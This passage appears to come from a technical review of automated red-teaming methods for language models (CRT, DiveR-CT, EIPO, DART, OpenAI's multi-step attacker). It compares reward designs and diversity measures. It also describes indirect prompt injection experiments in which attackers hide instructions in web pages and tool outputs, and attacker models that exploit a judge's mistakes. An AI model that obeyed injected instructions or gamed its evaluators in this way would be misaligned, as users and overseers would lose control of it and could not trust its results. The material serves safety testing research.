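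In principle, one attacker could learn to write all the pooled prompts, so a frontier over all conceivable attackers would have no inward bend on this measure. But training covers only the attackers that a particular network can reach. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, argue that the relation between a language model's parameters and its scores is irregular enough to make fixed reward weights unreliable, so they change the weights during training. On math problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity, one version of their method beat fixed weights on all three aims in some settings but lost accuracy in others.

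No published CRT experiment shows whether the frontier between attack success and diversity bends inward. Success falls sharply at a high entropy weight, which would fit such a bend, but the tested weights were too far apart to distinguish a sudden drop from a steep, continuous decline.

A constraint avoids the difficulty. If the tester asks for the most successful attacker with a diversity of at least 0.25, the answer is C, since A fails the requirement and B succeeds less often. More generally, De Weer and colleagues state that a suitable set of limits can recover any point on the frontier, whatever its shape. However, a limit can be impossible to meet. No attacker in the example reaches a diversity of 0.70, so a tester who required it would get no answer, whereas a weighted sum always selects an attacker.

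### Keeping novelty from taking over

Hong and colleagues name a more practical limitation. The novelty weights need tuning to keep novelty from dominating the reward, and the right values can depend on the model or task. They used the same weights in all their experiments, which suggests some robustness, but at these weights novelty can easily outweigh attack success. Suppose a prompt always succeeds, with a judge's score of 1, but the attacker has written it many times, so its self-BLEU is 1 and its average cosine similarity is 0.6. Its reward is −0.6, while a completely new prompt that fails gets about 0. With novelty weights of 0.25, the repeated success would get 0.6 and the new failure would still get about 0.

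Rewarding novelty helps while the attacker still has successful attacks to find, because it moves the search away from those already found. When the target rarely fails, the same reward can keep the attacker producing prompts that are new but harmless. The researchers suggest replacing their training algorithm with one that prioritizes the main reward and pursues novelty second.

Another remedy comes from work on mathematical reasoning. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, report that simply adding a curiosity bonus can be unstable, because the model may learn to write surprising but poor answers. They therefore cap the bonus in proportion to the main reward:

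total reward = r + ω · min(|r| / κ, α · B)

Here r is the main reward, B is the bonus, α scales the bonus before the comparison, κ sets the cap, and ω is a weight that shrinks during training. If this formula were applied to red teaming with κ = 4 and ω = 1, a prompt that the judge scores at 0.8 could gain at most 0.2 for novelty, and one scored at 0.1 could gain at most 0.025. A prompt that fails completely would gain nothing, so no amount of novelty could raise its reward above that of a clear success.

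In Dai and colleagues' tests on a 4-billion-parameter model, the capped bonus raised average accuracy on four sets of math problems from 48.2% to 50.6%. The gain depended on reducing ω over time, since accuracy stayed at 48.2% when ω was held constant. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early and then cut it abruptly.

That schedule may not suit red teaming. A model solving mathematics problems can stop exploring once it has found the right answer, but a red-teaming attacker needs to stay varied to the end. Removing the bonus would leave it with the same incentive to repeat itself that CRT was designed to counter. The cap is also a problem at the start of training, when most prompts fail and the attacker most needs a reason to try something new. Dai and colleagues' bonus also differs from CRT's because it measures how unlikely an answer is under the current model and keeps no record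 of past answers. They had tried a record based on embeddings, but most of the answers fell into the same few groups. Those answers were long chains of reasoning, and short attack prompts may be easier to tell apart.

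## Diversity as the objective, success and fluency as constraints: DiveR-CT

CRT maximises the judge's score and novelty together, so its designers have to decide in advance how much weight to give each. DiveR-CT, by Zhao and colleagues, instead maximises novelty and only requires the judge's score to reach a level that the tester sets.

DiveR-CT argues that differences near the top of the classifier's harmfulness scale matter little. A tester gains almost nothing from a reply that scores 0.96 rather than 0.83, and because the classifier is imperfect, a person might find the 0.83 reply more harmful. An attacker that maximizes the score therefore loses prompt diversity for very little benefit. Constraints usually limit what a learner can do, but here they give it more freedom, because the replies only need to be harmful enough.

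### The constrained problem

Let N(x) be the novelty of prompt x, R(y) the judge's score for the reply, and F(x) the fluency score. The problem is to

maximise the average of N(x)  
subject to: average R(y) ≥ s and average F(x) ≥ f

N(x) adds up two novelty rewards, one for wording and one for meaning, each with a weight of 1. It also includes a small KL penalty and a small entropy bonus. The researchers ran the method with s at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. (They write the judge's score as a negative cost, so their thresholds are −0.9, −0.7 and −0.5.)

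The fluency level f is less clear. The paper defines the fluency cost as minus the probability that a prompt is clean text, and limits this cost to 0.1. Since the cost defined this way is never positive, the limit would have no effect. The settings label the cost "not clean", which suggests that the researchers limited the probability that a prompt is *not* clean text. In that case, f is 0.9.

Both constraints apply to averages because the researchers found enforcing them on every prompt impractical. This weakens their argument about scores of 0.96 and 0.83. As long as the constraint has any weight in training, a prompt that scores 0.96 still receives more reward than one that scores 0.83. The attacker stops gaining from higher scores only when the average is well above s and the weight has fallen.

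An average score is also different from a success rate. If replies average 0.7, the share scoring at least 0.5 could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. It would be 40% if that share scored 1 and the rest scored just under 0.5, and 100% if every reply scored 0.7. In the experiments the success rate was close to s, probably because the judge scored most replies near 0 or near 1. If the judge often gave middling scores, the tester could not infer the success rate from s.

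### How the multipliers change

Lagrange multipliers turn the constrained problem into a single reward that ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise:

N(x) + λ₁ · (R(y) − s) + λ₂ · (F(x) − f)

Subtracting s and f changes every prompt's reward by the same amount, so it has no effect on which prompts the attacker prefers. With fixed multipliers, this is a weighted sum like CRT's. But DiveR-CT updates the multipliers as training goes on:

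λ ← λ · exp(0.2 · λ · v)

Here v is the shortfall, meaning the required level minus the latest batch's average, and 0.2 is the learning rate. Suppose s is 0.7, λ₁ is 1, and the latest batch has an average judge's score of 0.6. The shortfall is 0.1, so λ₁ rises to exp(0.02), or about 1.02. If the next batch averages 0.8, the shortfall is −0.1 and λ₁ falls back to almost exactly 1. (The researchers also carry over a little of each change into the next, which this example ignores.)

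The updates grow with the multiplier. At λ₁ = 5, the same shortfall of 0.1 raises it by about 10%, to 5.53. At the start of training, when almost every reply scores near 0, the shortfall is about 0.7, so by this formula λ₁ would climb from 1 to the cap of 10 in eight updates. The researchers report that it did rise quickly to its cap, and in the run they plot it stayed there for roughly the first 200 of 2,000 steps.

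Training also divides the weighted sum by 1 + λ₁ + λ₂, which keeps the size of the updates stable. Novelty has a third of the total weight when both multipliers are 1, but only a twelfth when λ₁ is at its cap of 10 and λ₂ is 1. Training therefore puts less emphasis on variety until the attacker has found enough harmful replies.

### Novelty measured against the nearest prompts

The second change is to the reward for novelty in meaning. CRT bases this reward on a new prompt's average cosine similarity to all the attacker's earlier prompts. Zhao and colleagues show that this signal weakens as the number of earlier prompts grows. If the attacker has written t prompts and then nearly repeats the last one, its reward changes by at most 2/(t + 1). After 100,000 prompts, that is 0.00002, far too little to discourage repetition.

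Averaging also loses information about where the earlier prompts lie. If all the vectors have length 1, a prompt's average similarity to the history equals its similarity to the mean of the earlier vectors. Two prompts equally far from that mean earn the same reward, even if one has a thousand near-copies in the history and the other has none. An attacker can therefore find an outlying topic, earn a high reward and stay on it.

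DiveR-CT averages over only the k most similar earlier prompts, with k = 16:

B(x) = −(1/k) · (sum of cosine similarities between x and its k nearest earlier prompts)

In a hypothetical example, a prompt has a similarity of 0.3 to each of its 16 nearest neighbours and an average similarity of 0.1 to 100,000 earlier prompts. The attacker then keeps writing exact copies of it.

| Copies already written | Nearest-neighbour reward | Whole-history reward |
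|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.30 | −0.1000 |
| 1 | −0.34 | −0.1000 |
| 8 | −0.65 | −0.1001 |
| 16 | −1.00 | −0.1001 |

Each copy replaces one of the original neighbours in the set, so the reward reaches its minimum after 16 copies. By then, the whole-history reward has barely changed.

CRT's self-BLEU reward still penalises exact copies, so fading matters most for paraphrases, which keep the same meaning but avoid the wording penalty. Zhao and colleagues plotted the average position of each batch of prompts in two dimensions. CRT's prompts moved mainly in one direction during training, while DiveR-CT's were more scattered. The plot discards most of the information in the vectors, but a reward for moving away from a single mean would be expected to produce this drift.

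### Why training can swing between two attackers

In the earlier example with three attackers, A had a success rate of 0.95 and a diversity of 0.05, C had 0.70 and 0.25, and B had 0.40 and 0.60. No weighted sum could select C. Maximizing diversity with success constrained to at least 0.70 selects C, because B fails the constraint and C is more diverse than A.

Training, however, never applies the constraint exactly. It maximises diversity + λ · (success − 0.70), which gives

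| λ | A | C | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.36 | B |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | A and B tie |
| 1.2 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.24 | A |

C's total is 0.25 whatever the value of the multiplier λ, and at least one of A and B always has a higher total. When λ is below 1, training moves towards B, whose success rate is too low, so λ rises. Once λ passes 1, training moves towards A, whose success rate is higher than necessary, so λ falls. If both moves are quick, the attacker swings between A and B and never settles on C.

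Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe similar behaviour in a small problem. An agent moves between three places and must spend at least a third of its time in each of the two outer ones and as much of the rest as possible in the middle. Choosing at random among the available moves solves the problem, but maximising a weighted sum of the three rewards does not. If the weights are unequal, the agent stays permanently in one outer place or never visits at least one of them. If they are equal, every behaviour earns the same, so the reward gives no guidance. When the multipliers keep changing, the agent switches between behaviours that each break a requirement, yet it meets both requirements on average over time.

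In the case Calvo-Fullana and colleagues study, the random solution ties with the alternatives at the critical weights, whereas C loses outright. They rely on a proof that the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version have the same best value when the agent may use any behaviour, including random mixtures. The three attackers lack this property because nobody has trained an attacker that mixes A and B. Still, in both cases, a developer cannot stop training at an arbitrary moment and expect the current model to meet the constraint.

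Zhao and colleagues report a "waving" pattern in DiveR-CT. The judge's average score repeatedly rose above and fell below the required level, and its multiplier followed after a short delay. The fluency multiplier moved in smaller waves. They cite Calvo-Fullana and colleagues for the pattern and suggest that small changes to the attacker's weights are enough to move the attacker across the limit.

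They also argue that the waves help. A robot that keeps breaking a safety limit is dangerous, but a red-teaming run is meant to produce prompts, so the attacker itself doesn't need to be steady. While the multiplier is low, the attacker can leave a topic it has exhausted. When the multiplier rises again, the record of earlier prompts pushes the attacker towards a different successful topic. They compare these phases to small resets.

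The three-attacker example supports this argument. A run that swings between A and B collects prompts from both, and the previous section showed that such a pool can match C's success rate and beat its diversity. A tester who wants the prompts is better off with the swinging run than with the exact solution, but a tester who wants a finished attacker might be left with A or B.

Whether this happened in the experiments is open to interpretation. A multiplier that reacts late can overshoot and produce waves even when the frontier has no inward bend. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) note in *RedRFT* that such multipliers are sensitive to how fast they update. Zhao and colleagues did not compare their runs with steadier ones at the same success rate, but they found only minimal differences in the results across multiplier learning rates of 0.005, 0.1 and 0.2. A forty-fold change would probably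 alter the waves a good deal, so this is weak evidence that the waves matter less than the reset argument implies.

### Results at matched success rates

In the main comparison, the attacker and the target were both copies of a small instruction-following GPT-2. The researchers ran CRT with its usual weight of 1.0 on the judge's score, then lowered the weight to 0.4 and 0.3 to bring its success rates close to DiveR-CT's at the two lower thresholds. This removes the ambiguity of comparing a more successful method with a more diverse one.

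The table gives averages and standard errors over three runs. Higher numbers mean more success or more diversity. The first Vendi column is based on embeddings and the second on shared runs of words, and both are computed on samples of 1,000 prompts.

| Method | Success rate | Mean embedding distance | Vendi, embeddings | 1 − self-BLEU | Vendi, wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.885 ± 0.014 | 0.031 ± 0.007 | 0.010 ± 0.000 | 0.037 ± 0.014 | 0.004 ± 0.000 |
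| CRT, weight 1.0 | 0.868 ± 0.013 | 0.360 ± 0.024 | 0.076 ± 0.012 | 0.570 ± 0.056 | 0.526 ± 0.154 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 0.869 ± 0.007 | 0.378 ± 0.012 | 0.110 ± 0.011 | 0.746 ± 0.047 | 0.728 ± 0.106 |
| CRT, weight 0.4 | 0.692 ± 0.028 | 0.363 ± 0.008 | 0.084 ± 0.004 | 0.802 ± 0.021 | 0.559 ± 0.149 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 0.686 ± 0.005 | 0.391 ± 0.022 | 0.123 ± 0.012 | 0.834 ± 0.024 | 0.964 ± 0.014 |
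| CRT, weight 0.3 | 0.444 ± 0.055 | 0.355 ± 0.040 | 0.083 ± 0.017 | 0.829 ± 0.020 | 0.767 ± 0.113 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 0.485 ± 0.003 | 0.402 ± 0.010 | 0.128 ± 0.005 | 0.843 ± 0.016 | 0.969 ± 0.010 |
| Zero-shot | 0.001 ± 0.000 | 0.018 ± 0.001 | 0.010 ± 0.000 | 0.533 ± 0.003 | 0.659 ± 0.004 |

DiveR-CT has a higher average than CRT on every diversity measure at all three levels of success. Its leads in mean embedding distance are 0.018, 0.028 and 0.047, which are small relative to the standard errors. Its lead in the Vendi score for embeddings is much clearer, at 45% to 54%. If the researchers divided these scores by the sample size, as seems likely, then at the highest success rate CRT's sample of 1,000 contained the equivalent of about 76 distinct prompts and DiveR-CT's about 110. The Vendi score also performed better than mean distance in tests by Su and colleagues.

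In the table, lowering DiveR-CT's threshold from 0.9 to 0.7 reduces attack success by 18 points and raises all four diversity measures, especially the two for wording. Lowering it further to 0.5 reduces success by another 20 points, and no diversity measure rises by more than its standard error at the 0.7 setting. Unless the tester wants milder replies for their own sake, 0.7 is a better choice than 0.5 for this target.

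The zero-shot row is hard to interpret. A success rate of 0.1% on about half a million prompts leaves only about 500 successful ones. Their wording is fairly varied, but a mean embedding distance of 0.018 would make their meanings almost identical, which is implausible for prompts from an untrained model.

An appendix adds measures for the whole collection of prompts, and DiveR-CT's lead on these is less consistent than the main text suggests. At the highest success rate, 55.5% of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 44.4% for CRT. At the middle success rate, CRT was slightly ahead, at 67.3% to 64.8%. The researchers also compared the prompts with a public dataset of harmful questions, which they treat as expert work. DiveR-CT's prompts overlapped with it more than CRT's at every success rate, but the zero-shot prompts overlapped most. Training seems to move an attacker's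 prompts further from the way people write, and DiveR-CT only reduces this effect.

The researchers also tested whether more diverse prompts are more useful for safety training. They fine-tuned the target to refuse each method's successful prompts, mixing in twice as many ordinary instructions to keep it helpful, and then attacked the resulting models with three public sets of harmful prompts. Models trained on DiveR-CT's prompts resisted best, followed by those trained on prompts from CRT and then from ordinary reinforcement learning. General ability did not decline. Because the test prompts came from elsewhere, the result does not depend on measuring diversity with an embedding model or a count of shared words.

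Still, the examples suggest that the attacker can repeat a strategy while changing the topic. Half of DiveR-CT's ten examples against the main target request humour or satire. Neither novelty reward is designed to detect this kind of repetition.

### Where the improvement comes from

Unlike CRT, DiveR-CT constrains the judge's score and fluency, and it compares each prompt's meaning only with that of the nearest prompts. Zhao and colleagues ran versions that changed one of these three differences at a time.

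| Version | Success rate | Mean embedding distance | Vendi, embeddings | 1 − self-BLEU | Vendi, wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 0.686 | 0.391 | 0.123 | 0.834 | 0.964 |
| Same, fluency as a reward | 0.681 | 0.385 | 0.120 | 0.811 | 0.961 |
| Same, whole history | 0.692 | 0.411 | 0.117 | 0.792 | 0.896 |
| Same, one nearest prompt | 0.682 | 0.388 | 0.113 | 0.837 | 0.899 |
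| CRT, weight 0.4 | 0.692 | 0.363 | 0.084 | 0.802 | 0.559 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 0.485 | 0.402 | 0.128 | 0.843 | 0.969 |
| CRT with 16 nearest prompts, weight 0.4 | 0.481 | 0.387 | 0.102 | 0.834 | 0.848 |
| CRT, weight 0.3 | 0.444 | 0.355 | 0.083 | 0.829 | 0.767 |

Constraining fluency instead of rewarding it raised every diversity measure slightly, but by less than the standard error of the runs. The paper describes this as a slight improvement, but three runs per version are too few to confirm it.

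The nearest-neighbour reward accounts for part of the gap between CRT and DiveR-CT. At a threshold of 0.5, adding this reward to CRT closed 36% to 68% of the gap, depending on the measure, including about 42% on the Vendi score for embeddings.

The version of DiveR-CT that compares prompts with the whole history uses CRT's novelty measure instead of the nearest-neighbour reward. It has the same success rate as CRT at a weight of 0.4, so the comparison isolates the effect of the constraints fairly well. Its self-BLEU result is no better than CRT's, but its Vendi score for embeddings is 0.117 against CRT's 0.084, a gain about 85% as large as the full method's. Since the fluency constraint contributes little, most of this gain probably comes from constraining the judge's score, or from related changes in training such as estimating novelty, harm and fluency separately.

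The two estimates overlap because the changes do not simply add up. Each helps considerably on its own, and the second adds less once the first is in place. The results also come from different levels of success. (Zheng and colleagues' version of DiveR-CT constrains only fluency and still beats CRT, which their shared code may help to explain along with the nearest-neighbour reward.)

The constraint could make it easier to select a balance that weights could already reach, or it could produce balances that no fixed weight gives. The evidence that it makes selection easier is strong. DiveR-CT's success rates landed within about three points of the thresholds and varied little between runs, with standard errors of at most 0.007. The effect of changing CRT's weights is much less predictable. Lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.4 reduced the success rate by 18 points, while lowering it from 0.4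 to 0.3 reduced it by another 25. Adding the nearest-neighbour reward at a weight of 0.4 reduced CRT's success rate from 0.692 to 0.481, so changing one term in the reward can mean that the weight on another needs retuning.

In principle, the constraint does not widen the range of trade-offs a single attacker can reach, because at any moment training maximises a weighted sum. But the researchers judge all the prompts from a run together, and a run with changing weights can combine prompts from several balances between success and diversity. DiveR-CT's collections were more varied than CRT's at equal success, even with the old novelty reward. The constraint therefore seems to give control over a single attacker and somewhat widen the range of trade-offs for a collection, with the nearest-neighbour reward widening it further. The paper does not compare DiveR-CT with CRT runs pooled from several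 fixed weights, which would show how much of the wider range comes simply from mixing.

### A second judge

An attacker that trains against a judge can raise its score by exploiting the judge's mistakes, without drawing more harmful replies from the target. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Zhao and colleagues expected less of it from DiveR-CT, because an attacker that has met its threshold gains less from raising its score further. They tested this by scoring the same replies with a second classifier that was not used in training.

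In the high-success group, success rates fell considerably under the second judge, most of all for ordinary reinforcement learning. They fell less in the middle group and rose in the low group. DiveR-CT had the highest success rate under the second judge in all three groups, although the methods in each group had been about equal under the first.

The pattern across groups fits the idea that harder optimisation exploits the judge more, but it does not measure overoptimisation alone. The rise in the low group shows that the second judge flags some replies that the first does not, so the two disagree for reasons unrelated to training. Comparing methods within a group is more informative, because the same difference between judges affects every method.

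It is also unclear which classifier served as the second judge. The paper's main text names one built for Danish, which would be an odd choice for English replies, but an appendix names an English hate-speech classifier from Facebook. The result would be much more convincing if the appendix is right.

Repetition makes overoptimisation worse. Most of the printed examples from ordinary reinforcement learning are close variants of one question about anatomy, and the judge rated some clumsy but harmless definitions as more than 90% likely to be toxic. When nearly all of an attacker's prompts are alike, its success rate can depend on a single mistake by the judge. A varied set of prompts depends less on any one mistake, so some of DiveR-CT's advantage under the second judge may come from its diversity rather than the threshold.

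In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the attackers with a different judge, Meta's Llama Guard 2, which classifies the prompt and reply together and detects more kinds of harm. DiveR-CT again matched CRT's success rate (0.864 against 0.859) with a higher Vendi score for embeddings (0.110 against 0.070). It also produced prompts about breaking into computer systems, which had not appeared with the first judge or in the other methods' results. An attacker can discover a type of fault only if its judge detects that type, however strongly the reward favours novelty.

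### Harder targets and the default weight

Zhao and colleagues also attacked two chat models that Meta had trained for safety, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 384,000 prompts per run. They left the weight on the judge's score at 1.0 for CRT and ordinary reinforcement learning. For DiveR-CT they chose a threshold of 0.6, which matched the success rate of ordinary reinforcement learning.

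CRT's success rate fell sharply on both targets. Harmful replies were harder to obtain, and novelty dominated CRT's reward, as the previous section described. DiveR-CT's multiplier could rise until the judge's score carried enough weight, and the method kept a higher success rate than CRT and generally better diversity.

This comparison is less fair than the main one, because the researchers tuned CRT's weight to match success rates on the easy target but did not retune it here. A higher weight might have restored much of CRT's success. The experiment still shows that a weight chosen for one target can fail on another, and that a threshold transfers better.

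A more serious problem is that the replies counted as successes on these targets may not be harmful. The paper prints 18 replies from the two Llama models that the judge classed as toxic, and none contains clear harm. All six replies to prompts from ordinary reinforcement learning are refusals, including one that declines to supply pictures and still scores 83%. Several replies to DiveR-CT's prompts are sarcastic remarks of the kind requested. The researchers also limited each reply to 20 tokens, so the judge had little text to classify.

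A constraint can make this worse. If a target almost never misbehaves, an attacker can reach an average score of 0.6 only by finding replies that the judge misclassifies, and the multiplier keeps rising until the attacker reaches that score or the multiplier hits its cap. With a fixed weight, the tester can at least see from the low success rate that harmful replies are scarce. But when the attacker meets a constraint through misclassified replies, the success rate looks normal, and the tester has to read the replies to find the judge's errors.

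### Other ways to divide the aims

A tester can also reverse the constraint so that success comes first. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) introduced EIPO, a method of this kind for reinforcement learning in general. Hong later led the work on CRT, and the CRT researchers suggest this kind of algorithm for keeping novelty secondary.

EIPO maximises task reward plus a novelty bonus, on the condition that

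task reward of the curious learner = highest task reward any learner could earn

Nobody knows the right-hand side in advance, so EIPO trains a second learner on task reward alone and compares the two learners. If the curious learner earns less task reward, a multiplier α rises, which increases the task reward's weight, 1 + α. If it earns as much or more, α levels off or falls, and novelty regains influence.

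On 61 Atari games, a curious learner with a fixed novelty weight had a 49% chance of outscoring one with no curiosity. EIPO had a 65% chance of outscoring the learner with no curiosity, and a 59% chance of outscoring a version that steadily reduced the novelty weight during training. In most games α rose over time, but in some it fell because the learner needed more exploration near the end, so no single schedule would have suited every game.

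Atari players care only about the score, so novelty is useful to them only as a route to more points, whereas a red-teaming tester wants variety for its own sake. EIPO's condition would require a success rate of 0.95 and so select A from the three attackers, despite A's diversity of 0.05. DiveR-CT lets the tester deliberately accept a lower success rate. EIPO fits better when the tester suspects that the attacker has missed the most effective prompts, since exploration might then improve success as well.

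A third approach constrains how far a prompt may move. Nöther, Singla and Radanović, in *Text-Diffusion Red-Teaming of Large Language Models*, a paper from the same 2025 conference as DiveR-CT, start with a set of reference prompts and look for a small change to each one that makes the target's reply as harmful as possible:

maximise the average judge's score  
subject to: distance from each reference prompt ≤ ε

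The DART attacker adds a vector to the embedding of the reference prompt and then converts the result back into text. Training applies a penalty of max(0, length of the vector − ε), multiplied by a fixed weight, so vectors no longer than ε are not penalized. Unlike DiveR-CT, DART does not adjust the weight when the attacker exceeds this limit. Because the limit applies to the vector and not the text, the researchers separately measure how similar the final text is to the reference prompt.

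They plotted success against similarity for budgets of 0.1, 0.5 and 2. At the two smaller budgets, DART found more harmful replies close to the reference prompts than attackers that rewrite the whole text. At a budget of 2, it succeeded far more often but was less likely to preserve the original intent. Success rates near the references were low, as expected when many prompts have no harmful version nearby.

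DART has no novelty reward. Its prompts are as varied as the references, so the tester chooses which subjects to cover, instead of leaving the attacker to find them, and can see where the gaps are. When Nöther and colleagues applied DART to prompts sorted by type of harm, the chat model Vicuna failed most often on controversial and adult topics and resisted attacks well on terrorism, self-harm and privacy. DiveR-CT can find a subject that nobody thought to list, as it did with computer intrusion, but if a subject is missing from its prompts, the target may be safe there or the attacker may never have tried it.

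## Multiplying the rewards: OpenAI's multi-step attacker

CRT adds the rewards for its different aims, and DiveR-CT turns some of those aims into constraints. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the rewards, so an attack that does badly on one aim receives little reward however well it does on the others. OpenAI, which produced the work, announced it in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) as a remedy for attackers that either repeat known strategies or produce new ones that fail.

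A language model first generates thousands of goals, either by brainstorming or by rewriting an existing collection of harmful requests. One goal might be to get the target to explain how to steal a car. Each goal comes with an example attack, which rarely works as written, and a yes-or-no question that a judge can use to check the target's reply.

### Four terms in one product

The attacker receives a goal and its example, and makes several attempts in a row. Each attempt earns

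R = success × similarity to the example × difference from earlier attempts × length

| Term | What raises it | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Success | A reply that meets the goal | The judge's score, 0 to 1 |
| Similarity to the example | Staying close to the example attack | An S-shaped curve on which a cosine similarity of 0.75 earns 0.5 |
| Difference | Being unlike the closest earlier attempt at the same goal | An S-shaped curve on which the batch average earns 0.5 |
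| Length | Being short | 1 for short attacks, falling to 0.5 for long ones |

Only three terms vary at any one time. On the first attempt, the researchers hold constant the term that rewards differing from earlier attempts, because there are none. On later attempts, they hold constant the term that rewards resembling the example, because those attempts no longer have to resemble it.

Rewarding similarity to the examples encourages variety because the examples differ from one another by design. An attacker that stays close to each one cannot use the same attack for every goal. The length term discourages attackers from padding their attacks with arbitrary text, which they had learned to do to make the attacks look different. The researchers also wanted short attacks because ordinary people are more likely to stumble on them.

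In training, the attacker makes five attempts per goal. After each one, it gets feedback on whether the attempt worked and whether it was too similar to earlier ones. CRT compares a new prompt with everything the attacker has written, but this method compares it only with other attempts at the same goal, so variety between goals has to come from the goals themselves.

The difference term is also relative to the batch. An attack scores 0.5 if it is exactly as novel as the batch average, so a batch in which every attack is equally repetitive scores the same as one in which every attack is equally novel. The term still favours the less repetitive attacks in a mixed batch, but it doesn't set a minimum level of variety as a constraint would.

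### What a product does to a neglected aim

Take two invented attacks, one successful but repetitive and the other moderately good at both aims.

| Attack | Success | Diversity | Sum | Product | Product with diversity rescaled to 0.5–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.495 |
| Balanced | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.30 | 0.450 |

The two attacks get nearly the same reward when the scores are added, but the balanced attack gets more than three times as much when they are multiplied. Multiplying also makes training push hardest to improve the attacker's lowest score. With a sum, adding 0.1 to either score adds 0.1 to the reward. With a product, adding 0.1 to the lopsided attack's diversity adds 0.09 to the reward, while adding 0.1 to its success adds only 0.01.

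This protection depends on letting a score fall close to zero. The last column shows that the lopsided attack wins once the diversity score cannot drop below 0.5. Beutel and colleagues applied this floor only to the length term, which they considered less important than the others, so an attacker that ignores length completely loses at most half its reward.

They needed a floor somewhere in the product because if one term is almost zero for every attack the attacker writes, all the rewards are almost zero, and training can't distinguish good attacks from bad ones.

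For a single attack, the product amounts to an equally weighted sum of logarithms:

log R = log(success) + log(similarity) + log(difference) + log(length)

A larger number has a larger logarithm, so the product and its logarithm rank individual attacks in the same order. Doubling any term has the same effect, whether it rises from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 0.4 to 0.8. But the two versions can rank attackers differently when training averages over many attacks. Suppose one attacker writes attacks with products of 0.90 and 0.01 in equal numbers, and another always writes attacks with a product of 0.30. The first has the higher average product, 0.455 to 0.30, but the second has the higher average logarithm. Training on the product therefore discourages neglecting any one term within an attack, but an attacker can still score well by mixing many worthless attacks with some excellent ones.

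Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give a reason to prefer logarithms. They treat each score as the probability that a text is good in one respect. If the judgements are independent for a given text, the product is the probability that it is good in every respect. In their example, one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two properties, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Adding the usual reward-model scores, which are log-odds, produces a tie. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second. Only the success term among OpenAI's four resembles such a probability, so the argument supports the company's formula only loosely.

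A product can also select a balance that no weighted sum can. The earlier example had three attackers: A (0.95 for success, 0.05 for diversity), B (0.40, 0.60) and C (0.70, 0.25). No weighted sum could select C. B has the highest plain product, 0.24, but if the tester squares success before multiplying, C wins with 0.123, against 0.096 for B and 0.045 for A. This is possible because points with equal products lie on a curve, which can reach into a shallow dent in the frontier that the straight line of a weighted sum cannot. OpenAI gave its terms equal powers and did not try others, so its experiments did not test this possibility.

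### Taking the goal out of the embedding

Even with varied goals, the attackers tended to find one formula, such as asking for a satirical opinion piece, and fill in a new subject each time. Ordinary embedding distance counts such attacks as different because their subjects differ. Beutel and colleagues therefore built a measure of difference in style or tactics:

1. An embedding model turns each attack p into a vector φ(p). It does the same for the example attacks of all the goals in the batch.
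2. A standard calculation called a QR decomposition finds a set of perpendicular directions, Q, that together cover everything in which the example attacks vary. The researchers treat these directions as describing the goals.
3. The matrix P = Q(QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀ projects a vector onto those directions, which isolates its goal part.
4. Subtracting the goal part leaves the style part: φ_style(p) = φ(p) − φ(p)P.
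5. The raw difference score is one minus the highest cosine similarity between the new attack's style part and that of any earlier attempt.

A four-dimensional toy example shows the effect. The first two dimensions stand for the goals of theft and slander, and the last two for the styles of satire and storytelling. A satirical attack about theft is (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0), a satirical attack about slander is (0, 0.8, 0.6, 0), and a story about theft is (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6).

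| Pair | Similarity before projection | Similarity after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Satire about theft, satire about slander | 0.36 | 1 |
| Satire about theft, story about theft | 0.64 | 0 |

Before projection, changing the subject looks like the bigger change. Afterwards, only the change of manner counts.

With real embeddings, the projection removes some style along with the subject, because the example attacks have a style as well as a goal. It also removes more of each vector when the batch contains more distinct examples, and what remains may not represent tactics well.

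### Hiding instructions in other people's text

Both experiments used GPT-4 Turbo as the target. The attackers were models about the size of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. The researchers trained three copies of each attacker, then had every attacker make ten attempts at each of a set of new goals, always choosing its most likely wording.

One experiment concerned indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the target reads on a user's behalf. The goals were mostly harmless in themselves, such as making the target include a particular link or answer an unrelated question. The researchers trained the attackers on 4,664 cases involving web pages and tested them on 1,102 involving the output of software tools. No general classifier can recognise success, because a link may be appropriate in one reply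 and the result of an injection in another. The researchers therefore judged success only by the goal-specific question, which ruled out a comparison with CRT.

The table gives averages over the ten attempts. Both diversity columns are average cosine distances, the last one after projection.

| Method | Success rate | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one example | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
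| Single-step training | 0.32 ± 0.10 | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 |
| Multi-step training | 0.42 ± 0.04 | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 |
| Multi-step training, style measure | 0.35 ± 0.03 | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |

Training raised the success rate from almost nothing to between a third and two fifths, with very little loss of overall diversity. The paper credits multi-step training with bringing diversity close to the untrained attacker's level, but single-step training kept diversity just as high on average. The advantage of multi-step training appears within a sequence, where later attempts are more varied than early ones.

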